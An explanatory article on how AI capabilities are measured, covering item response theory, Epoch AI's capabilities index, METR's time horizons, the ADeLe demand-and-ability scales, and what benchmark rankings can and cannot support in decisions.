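The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability θ and difficulty b. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, because exp(1) is about 2.72 and 2.72/3.72 is 0.73. On an item of difficulty 2, the gap is −1 and the chance falls to 27%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

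Nobody knows θ or b beforehand. The evaluator starts with a table of results that has a row for each model and a column for each item. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that would make those results most likely. Chess ratings work similarly. Beating a strong player raises a rating more than beating a weak one, but the strong player's rating is also an estimate from past games. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the gaps unchanged, so the evaluator must choose where to put zero.

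This method can compare models that took different tests, as long as something connects the tests, such as a model that took both. Suppose model A scores 73% on a set of equally easy items and 27% on a set of equally hard ones, and model B takes only the hard set and scores 50%. If we give the easy set a difficulty of 0, then A's ability is 1, the hard set's difficulty is 2, and B's ability is also 2. B should therefore score about 88% on the easy set. This prediction relies on both sets requiring the same ability, and three scores are too few to check that.

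### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index joins benchmarks in the same way, using a method explained in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and few models have been tested on all of them. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They linked the benchmarks through models tested on several of them, so they left out any model with scores on three or fewer.

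They used each model's average score on a benchmark, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function from the one-parameter formula, σ(x) = exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)). The extra term α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep curve, because a model that can answer one of them can answer most of the others.

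The researchers set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Ho and colleagues admit that such a number is hard to interpret by itself, and suggest comparing it with the gap between familiar models. For example, o1-mini scored 2.16, about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year.

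The published index rescales these numbers. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, a model at 174 is not twice as capable as one at 87. The scores can be used to rank models and, given a benchmark's slope and difficulty, to predict a model's result on it.

### METR's time horizon

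METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, expresses a model's ability in a unit that everyone knows, which is working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method as a form of IRT in which the time people need takes the place of estimated difficulty. They analysed METR's set of 228 software tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. METR obtains a time horizon as follows:

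1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, usually about four times in all.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For 29% of the tasks it could not get usable times, and relied on an expert's value instead.
3. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results.
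4. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t.
5. It reads off the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

so each doubling of task length lowers the log odds of success by β. At p = 50% the left side is zero, and the time horizon is therefore 2^(α/β). METR's original figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If t is in minutes, the curve through those two points has α ≈ 4.01 and β ≈ 0.565.

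A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not depend on how long the model takes.

METR originally fitted a separate slope β for each model. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better on eleven of twelve measures. A shared slope brings the method closer to the one-parameter formula, in which models differ only in ability.

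### Horizons of more than a day's work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

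The full title of the update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that locating the 50% point requires tasks that the model often fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes changes made to the tests in January, acknowledged that few such tasks remained for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

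Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost over a million dollars. By the time the results are in, measuring the newest models may require even longer tasks.

Work that no program can score is also hard to place on a single scale. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But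 Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Expert verdicts don't provide a doubling time, and experts may disagree about where the bar is.

### Different tasks, different horizons

The January changes also showed how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

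METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new set has a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks. The estimates were also uncertain. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's new horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

A statistical correction for difficulty cannot prevent this. The correction works well if the clinic adds more letters of a kind already in the test, because the evaluator knows how hard those letters are. But letters in poor handwriting are hard in a different way, so if the clinic adds them, some models will gain relative to others, and no adjustment for overall difficulty will restore the old results.

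The human times also contain errors, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much they could affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

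The doubling time is more stable because many errors affect all horizons in the same proportion. If every human time were double what it should be, every horizon would be too, but horizons would still take the same number of months to double. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. For example, if METR timed its best engineers on its hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

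Epoch AI's index has similar weaknesses. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although no model would have changed. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because most models score near zero on them, and such scores give little information about how capable a model must be to start succeeding.

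Perfect scores also cause trouble, because in Ho and colleagues' formula only a model of infinite capability would score exactly 100%. Analysts therefore have to replace them with slightly lower scores. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which combines the scores with prior assumptions about the quantities it estimates. Barry (2026) recommends this version in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* for its better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how analysts handle perfect scores.

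### The debate over units

Judging whether AI progress is speeding up, or whether one release was a bigger step than another, requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal improvements, not just a ranking. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists, though the paper accepts that the order of benchmark scores is usually right. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but one point on a benchmark could be a tiny improvement or an enormous one.

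IRT appears to solve this problem, since each point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. But the scale can be stretched without changing a single prediction. Write A for exp(θ) and B for exp(b), and the formula becomes

A / (A + B)

Three models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale are evenly spaced. On the new one their abilities are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second improvement looks much bigger than the first. Both scales give the same chance of success on every item, so no test result could show which spacing is right.

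The same choice explains why one chart can show steady progress and another explosive growth. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores rose roughly in a straight line over time, whereas METR's horizons grow exponentially. They related the two with

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

which gives an answer in minutes. By this formula, every 0.19 points of capability doubles the horizon, so a steady 0.55 points a year multiplies it by about 7.6. The straight line and the exponential can therefore describe the same progress.

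Time at least has a meaning outside the test. "The horizon doubled" is a definite claim about tasks, and someone who wants to predict when models will complete week-long software tasks with a 50% success rate doesn't need a universal unit of capability. Lewis's objection applies to the further claim that the model became twice as capable.

Even within METR's tasks, the same multiple of human time does not always represent the same increase in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian used IRT to estimate how difficult each task was for 26 AI systems, then related difficulty to log time with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that could do 3-minute tasks needed little more ability to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, required a much larger gain in ability.

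The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line, especially in that range. The curve makes some of the early growth in horizons less impressive, but Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They measure difficulty in log odds, which is itself a choice of unit, so their result doesn't fully answer Lewis.

A policy that depends on the speed of AI progress needs to specify the scale used to measure it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that depends partly on whether overall capabilities are progressing twice as fast as before AI contributed much to AI research. If time horizons double every four months, the rate of progress is constant on a logarithmic scale but always increasing when measured in hours, because going from 16 hours to 32 takes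 the same four months as going from 1 hour to 2 and adds sixteen times as much.

On their own scale, Ho and colleagues found that the leading models began improving 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, going from 0.352 to 0.689 points a year. Their method is better at flagging a possible acceleration than at confirming one, because it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted those subjects, and programs can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

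### Uneven skills behind one number

Suppose a model scores 73% on a coding benchmark and 27% on an image benchmark of the same difficulty and slope. The best-fitting single capability score predicts 50% on both, which is wrong by 23 points on each. A company relying on that score would underestimate the model for programming and overestimate it for work with photographs.

Ho and colleagues found milder cases of this in real data. Several Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite Burnham, who found a second dimension of this kind in nearly the same data and called it "Claudiness". Still, one number per model fits most of the benchmarks fairly well. On those with more than 25 scores, it accounted for an average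 of 71% of the variation.

METR's time horizon covers a narrower range of work, so presenting it as a measure of general capability requires more evidence. Where longer tasks are no harder for AI than shorter ones, as on the Remote Labor Index, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time would have no clear meaning.

Performance can also differ between METR's tasks and other technical work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are less difficult and easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap could come from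 the estimation method, because METR did not measure these horizons directly. But even a much smaller gap would matter to anyone who expected a benchmark horizon to apply to everyday research.

### From half the time to almost every time

A person who can do a job half the time would not normally keep it. GPT-5's fitted curve indicates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises:

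| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's expected success |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 30 seconds | 99% |

The last row is not a literal estimate, because a result at such an extreme probability depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which is a reason to doubt that shape. But the gap between 50% and 80% alone is more than fivefold, and METR's headline figure does not show it.

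The 50% success rate is an average over tasks as well as attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon might succeed half the time on every two-hour task, and a user would then need to check everything it did. Or it might succeed every time on half of those tasks and never on the rest, and a user who learned which tasks it could do could then rely on it for those. Telling these cases apart requires results for individual tasks, with several attempts at each.

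### Whether estimated difficulty is circular

Voudouris and colleagues regard capabilities as dispositions, like fragility, and object that item response theory (IRT) usually doesn't measure dispositions. Its explanations are circular, since an item is rated as difficult because many models failed it, and their failure is then explained by the item being too difficult for their ability. IRT estimates both difficulty and ability from the same table of successes and failures, and neither estimate identifies what caused those results.

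As a result, two items can have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, such as an obscure fact in one and a long calculation in the other. Evaluators also can't use the estimates to write a new item of difficulty 2, because nobody knows which features would make it that hard. They can only write items and measure their difficulty by testing models on them. This is impossible for tasks that are too dangerous to test, and very hard for tasks whose answers no person can check.

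Someone who uses the scale for forecasting can reply that an estimate can predict results without explaining them. Chess ratings are circular in much the same way, and they predict who will win without explaining why anyone plays well. The circularity doesn't guarantee that abilities and difficulties estimated from some results will predict other results, so this has to be tested. Voudouris and colleagues accept that these scales are useful for comparing systems.

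Ho and colleagues provide some evidence for this defence. They fitted the relation between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested, then checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone. They also extended the trend in the best models' capability forward from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived. The trend only slightly underestimated the next year's progress, though a theory of what reasoning models did differently might have predicted the faster progress.

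These successes concern familiar benchmarks and overall trends. If the clinic wants to know whether its model can summarise case notes, a high index score is a reason to try it, but the index has no difficulty rating for that task, so the formula cannot produce a probability. The clinic would have to run the test it was hoping to avoid or find another way to judge the difficulty.

Voudouris and colleagues also object that a model's estimated capability can change when evaluators add or remove other models, even though its actual capability has not. If the one-parameter formula were exactly right, adding models would make the estimates more precise but would not shift them systematically, except through the choice of zero. But a group of new models that are unusually good at coding can make the coding benchmarks look easier. An older model whose position depended on those benchmarks would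 then move down the scale. The problem comes largely from uneven skills, so it would be worst for the models that a single number already describes badly.

METR's method avoids much of the circularity because it sets the length of a task by timing people or asking an expert, not by seeing which models fail. Nguyen and Fithian could therefore compare human time with how difficult the tasks were for AI, and they found that the two diverge between 2 and 30 minutes. A scale based only on models' results would have given them no outside measure for this comparison. Researchers can't tell from human time what makes a task hard for a model, so some rate the particular demands of each item instead.

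### The same answers under four theories

Jo and Wilson, in their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested how much the choice of statistical method affects the conclusions. They gave seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families eight tasks, four about words and four about reasoning or judgment, with the questions in several wordings. They then analysed the answers in four ways:

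- **Classical test theory** takes the average score.
- **IRT** estimates an ability from the results and the difficulty of the questions.
- **A cognitive diagnostic model** estimates separate skills, after the researchers have decided which skills each task requires.
- **A Bayesian network** also estimates skills, but allows some to depend on others.

The averages and IRT generally put the models in the same order. IRT separated some models that the averages could not, and needed fewer questions to do so. It also changed the apparent size of some differences. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on tasks about word categories and sarcasm, but IRT gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

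The two methods that estimate skills also mostly agreed, but they differed markedly on social reasoning. The models did badly at recommending films. In the cognitive diagnostic model, only weak social reasoning could explain this, so their scores for that skill fell. Jo and Wilson had included world knowledge as a further skill in the Bayesian network, and it could explain part of the poor performance, so the network's estimates of social reasoning were much higher from the same answers.

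Jo and Wilson conclude that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions. Their results support this better for skill scores than for rankings. In their experiment, a plain average usually gave the same best model as IRT, but whether a model appeared bad at social reasoning depended on whether the researchers had included world knowledge. Seven models are too few to say how often assumptions matter this much. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean, repeat the analysis under other plausible assumptions and try to explain any differences.

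## Predicting results from task demands and ability profiles

The clinic can learn from a single scale that a letter is hard to route, but not why. One letter may be hard because it uses rare medical terms, and another because the writer buried the request in a long account of a holiday. A model that knows the terms but overlooks buried requests will route only the first letter correctly. To predict this, an evaluator has to place both the letters and the model on several scales, one for each ability that routing a letter can require.

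*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to predict results from task demands and ability profiles. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), measures a model's capabilities in order to predict how it will do on particular items. Zhou and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026 with many further checks.

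### Rating what each item demands

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, divided into the natural, applied, social and formal sciences and everyday life. The other two cover features that can make an item harder without requiring more ability: how unusual it is, and its volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to finish it. An item made of ten easy additions has a higher volume than one easy addition, but it demands the same level of quantitative reasoning. (A nineteenth rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.)

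Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to "5 or above", and has a written rubric with three example items for each level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer an item at level l, so nearly everyone should manage level 1, about one person in ten level 2, and about one in 10,000 level 5. This rule guided the rubrics, but the levels do not come from testing people.

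The researchers collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which required 289,944 ratings. People usually took at least half an hour to rate 50 items on one scale, so rating everything by hand would have taken about 2,900 hours or more. The researchers used GPT-4o instead. For each rating, it received the rubric and the item, reasoned in writing and gave a whole number.

To check these ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items on each scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which they differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. Their agreement with each other before the discussion averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, and anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. Individual ratings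 could still differ widely. For example, the human raters gave a question about the results of fertilisation 0 for knowledge of applied science, while GPT-4o gave it 4. The human raters also belonged to the team that developed the method, so people who know only the rubrics might agree less.

### What existing benchmarks demand

The ratings describe what a benchmark requires, so they are useful even before anyone runs a model on it. Zhou and colleagues used them to look for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items cover only a narrow range of the ability it is supposed to measure, and it lacks specificity if they also depend heavily on other abilities. Both faults were common. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning was also considerably demanding on nearly every other scale. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

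The *Nature* version extends the analysis to benchmarks cited as evidence that language models can or cannot reason. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, places low demands on reasoning. One small DeepSeek model scored near the maximum on it but only 13.3% on the harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with much higher reasoning demands. These results would seem contradictory if both benchmarks were simply labelled "reasoning". On GPQA, the highest demands are for knowledge, while reasoning demands centre on level 3. The harder subset, GPQA-Diamond, does not demand more reasoning than the full set. This supports Reuel's doubt that a high GPQA score is evidence of graduate-level reasoning.

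In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues had models solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi with more and more pieces, and took the models' eventual failure as evidence that they could not reason. Zhou and colleagues reply that adding pieces mostly raises the volume and leaves the reasoning demands at middling levels. But keeping a long plan consistent is arguably part of reasoning. Whether to count it as volume instead depends on how "reasoning" is defined, which the ratings can't settle.

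### Estimating a model's abilities

The second half of the method is to run a model on the items and plot its success against demand on each scale. An item at level 2 for natural science might also require level 5 mathematics, so a model's failure on it would reveal little about its knowledge of science. For each level of a scale, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results, and the model's ability is roughly the level at which its chance of success is 50%.

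Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. If an evaluator repeated the level-5 items 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay the same because its success rate at each level would not change. Testing more models would not change its ability either, because each profile uses only one model's results. IRT estimates can change when more models are tested.

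The study covered 15 models, from the very weak Babbage-002, which got 10% of the items right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. All of them are now old. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. The finding about other minds is shaky because only about 300 items tested that ability.

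Zhou and colleagues say that their scales do not saturate as percentages do, because evaluators can always add higher levels. But evaluators can run out of sufficiently hard items. Very few high-quality items reached level 5, and the best models still solved many of those. To fit a curve, the researchers assumed that success falls to zero at level 20, and gave that assumption half the total weight. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on the assumption, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably be above 5 on many scales. The researchers propose using a second rubric, covering levels 5 to 10, for items already rated 5 or above.

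### Matching abilities to demands

Zhou and colleagues give an example with only four scales. A model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a new item has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Three of the model's abilities exceed what the item requires, but the second is 2 and the item requires 4. The researchers therefore predict that the model will fail, and they explain the failure by the second ability. The model would probably succeed if its second ability rose to 5, or if someone rewrote the item to demand only 1 on that scale.

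This prediction assumes that the model's other abilities cannot make up for its weakness. Sometimes one ability can replace another, as when someone who cannot see a friend's face recognises the friend by voice. In other cases every ability is necessary.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple formula for combining abilities. It turns each gap between ability a and demand d into a probability, σ(a − d), using the S-shaped function from IRT. The gaps in the example are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which become 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Apart from an extra term for guessing, the prediction is then

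S = (average of σ(a − d)^r)^(1/r)

The lower r is, the more the weakest ability counts. If r is 1, S is the ordinary average, which is 67% here. As r approaches 0, S approaches the geometric mean, 52%. If r is extremely negative, S is close to the lowest of the four probabilities, 12%.

The researchers tried r = 0, 0.25 and 1 on their real data, and 0.25 worked best. In their own example, that value gives 57%, so the formula doesn't predict failure, because it lets the model's other abilities compensate for the weak one. Predicting a result from a profile of abilities also requires a rule for how the abilities combine, and the right rule may differ from task to task.

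### How accurate the predictions are

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict one model's results from the demand ratings, using that model's record of successes and failures. Training took four seconds per model on an ordinary processor. The forest never uses the ability profile, so its accuracy is evidence that the demand ratings are informative, but not direct evidence for the profiles. The formula that uses the profiles was less accurate, with probabilities off by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point for the forest on familiar tasks.

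The table gives accuracy as AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The researchers held back some items from each task to test predictions on familiar tasks, and whole tasks or whole benchmarks for the harder tests. The figures in the last two rows come from the 2025 preprint.

| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
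| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only unusualness, volume and guessing | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o's single rating of difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| The question's text, read by a specially trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama model predicted as well as the ratings did, but it needed 300 hours of training on a graphics processor. The ratings predicted better on unfamiliar material, and on new benchmarks the word summary did slightly worse than guessing. One would expect this if the scales describe something that carries over between tasks.

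But the single difficulty rating alone improved on guessing by about four-fifths as much as all 19 ratings did on new benchmarks. The researchers got this rating by asking GPT-4o how difficult each question was from 1 to 5. Overall difficulty therefore accounts for much of what makes a new item predictable, and the separate scales add a smaller amount.

Predictions also got worse for the reasoning models. In the preprint, AUC for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items and expect a more varied set of items to help. Until someone tests this, it would be risky to assume that the method works as well for today's models as it did for GPT-4o.

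The study also left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, because a program had to mark the results. That rule would have excluded GDPval's reports and spreadsheets. If the clinic wants to know whether its model can summarise case notes, it can rate that task on ADeLe's scales, which it could not do with an IRT index. But it would have no evidence that predictions for summaries are as accurate as those for exam questions.

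### Difficulty rated in advance

ADeLe avoids the circularity that Voudouris and colleagues object to in IRT, because GPT-4o rates each item from its text and the rubric, without information about which models fail it. The claim that higher demands cause more failures can therefore be tested. Zhou and colleagues tested it for each scale, using only items on which no other demand was higher. Success fell as demand rose on 17 of the 18 scales. The exception was spatial reasoning, which the researchers attribute to a lack of suitable items. The rubric may also not capture what makes spatial problems hard for language models.

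Arithmetic, one of the examples Voudouris and colleagues use to illustrate their approach, is a simpler case because an evaluator can count the demands. Suppose a model's success rate falls to 50% at 15 digits for one-step calculations and at 6 digits for four-step calculations. The evaluator can predict that the model will probably fail a four-step calculation with 10-digit numbers, and that either shorter numbers or fewer steps would help. ADeLe can cover far more kinds of task, but only by relying on a rater's judgment, because levels of demands such as "critical thinking" can't be counted.

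Zhou and colleagues intend their levels to work like lengths or weights, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. The random forest's accuracy supports the order of the levels but not the distances between them, because its decision trees only compare each rating with a cut-off. They would make the same predictions if the researchers renumbered levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

### Human categories and a machine rater

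The scales come largely from human psychology, with some influence from research on animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues adapted them, for example by dropping working memory, which they thought revealed little about AI systems. But the levels still reflect how many people could do something. A fact that one person in 10,000 knows may be easy for a language model, and a visual puzzle that any child can solve may be very hard.

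The researchers respond that people must be able to understand the scales, and that the scales are justified only if they predict results. They compared ADeLe with two other classifications, including Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals. Both predicted results much less well. This is good evidence that ADeLe's categories are better than those two, but not that they are the natural categories for describing a language model. The researchers call the list provisional and acknowledge that every such classification reflects a culture.

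Using one language model to rate test items for others could introduce bias. GPT-4o might give high ratings to whatever it finds hard, and it was the most predictable of the 15 models. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, the results were almost as accurate and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, so its predictability doesn't depend on rating the items itself. They also found almost no overall relation between GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters and its wrong answers. Prunty and colleagues add that the rater only applies a rubric, which contains the judgment of human experts.

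These replies address bias specific to GPT-4o better than bias that language models share. If several models misunderstand a type of question in the same way, replacing one with another as the rater won't reveal it. Ratings by people outside the project, especially of items on which models unexpectedly fail, would be a better check.

### Whether the named ability caused the failure

Zhou and colleagues describe the explanations as causal. In the four-scale example, the model fails because its second ability is too low. With real items, it is harder to tell which ability caused a failure, because demands tend to rise together. Ratings for learning and abstraction correlated at more than 0.8 with two other scales.

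The method for estimating abilities does not fully separate them either. Suppose a model reasons well but has little knowledge, and many items demand level 4 of both. Because the two demands are equal, these items count towards both curves, and the model's lack of knowledge will lower its estimated reasoning ability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on how demands correlate in the set of items. An estimated ability is therefore not quite as independent of the test as the Llama example suggests. Repeating items does not change it, but adding items that demand reasoning and little knowledge could.

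They reply that a correlation in today's benchmarks doesn't make two abilities the same. In their view, the scales are distinct as long as someone can write an item that demands a lot of one ability and none of the other, and future versions should include more such items. They also defend keeping all 19 ratings, even though six predict new benchmarks almost as well, because the most useful ratings differ between families of models. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for Llama models but not among the top ten for DeepSeek models, so dropping scales based on one family could harm predictions for another.

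Both replies are reasonable grounds for keeping the scales separate, but they don't establish that each scale corresponds to a cause. When quite different sets of ratings predict almost equally well, predictive accuracy can't show which explanation is right, but an experiment could. If a profile attributes a failure to missing knowledge, the evaluator can add the necessary facts to the question and change nothing else. If the profile is right, the model should then succeed much more often. Adding facts should make little difference where the profile attributes the failure to reasoning.

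Some users don't need to know the cause. Zhou and colleagues suggest using predictions to choose the best model for each request, or to withhold a request that the model is likely to get wrong. The clinic could have its staff handle those letters. For this use, the predictions only need to be accurate on the clinic's letters, and the clinic can check whether they are.

### From test items to jobs

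The workplace study that Prunty and colleagues published in August 2026 extends this method. Hernández-Orallo is an author of both, so it isn't an independent test. The study profiles six AI systems on a different set of 18 capabilities, which omits specialist knowledge and includes working memory, a capability Zhou and colleagues had rejected. The capabilities fall into four groups: memory, control of attention and goals, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills.

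Prunty and colleagues rate items from existing benchmarks, as ADeLe does. They avoid standard psychological tests because these are short and models have probably seen them or something similar in training. They also tested whether their method could recover the capabilities of simulated systems. This is a useful check on the statistics, but it can't show that real models have these capabilities.

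Ideally, they would have rated samples of real work on the same scales. They decided that this was rarely practical, because employees would have to rate huge numbers of tasks and few jobs have an existing collection of examples, so their survey of six occupational areas asked employees about importance instead. They reason that employees are bad at predicting what an AI system can do but good at describing what their own work requires.

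A prediction like the one in the four-scale example depends on how much of an ability a task demands, not on how important the ability is to the task. Employees might rate reading comprehension as equally essential for routing letters and for interpreting a disputed contract. But if routing demands level 2 and the contract demands level 5, a model with an ability of 3 will probably succeed at the first and fail at the second. The suitability scores would not show this difference.

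The study found that AI systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, and that different kinds of work relied on a shared core of capabilities. If these findings hold, the scores may rank AI systems in much the same order for most jobs. A company would then learn more about where all current systems are weak than about which one suits its accountants.

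## What each kind of result can support in decisions

A company choosing between two systems can often rely on scores to tell which is better, even if those scores are a poor measure of how well either one works. The best-known evidence comes from a rebuilt ImageNet test set, on which models' scores fell but their ranking hardly changed.

### When the order survives but the scores do not

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new set of 10,000 pictures, following the process used to make ImageNet as closely as they could. They chose pictures from the same photo site, Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They hired workers from the same online service to check the pictures, with the same instructions. Then they ran models from a decade of research on both sets.

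One of them, ResNet-152, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. The new accuracy of each model was close to

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

in percentage points, which gives 66.7% for ResNet-152. The formula converts one score into the other very well, but nobody could have known it before someone built the second test.

The researchers considered three explanations for the lower scores. Chance was too small, because it moves a score on 10,000 pictures by only about one point either way. The second explanation was that developers had spent years adjusting their models to the old pictures. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had been adjusted the most. They lost slightly less, since each extra point on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one. The researchers favoured the third explanation, that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could reproduce the old scores almost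 exactly by keeping only the easiest pictures they had collected.

On the new pictures, the top ImageNet model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2%, and ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place. Someone who used ImageNet to pick a model would therefore have picked a good one. But ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on ImageNet, would have fallen short for someone who needed 75% accuracy, even though the new pictures came from the same website.

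*Compass and certificate* (Koyejo, 2026) uses this result to explain why defenders and critics of benchmarks seldom persuade each other. The defenders are mostly developers, who need a compass, or a way to tell whether a change was an improvement. The critics mostly have in mind a certificate, which has to establish that a system is ready for use. A benchmark that is good for the first purpose can be worthless for the second.

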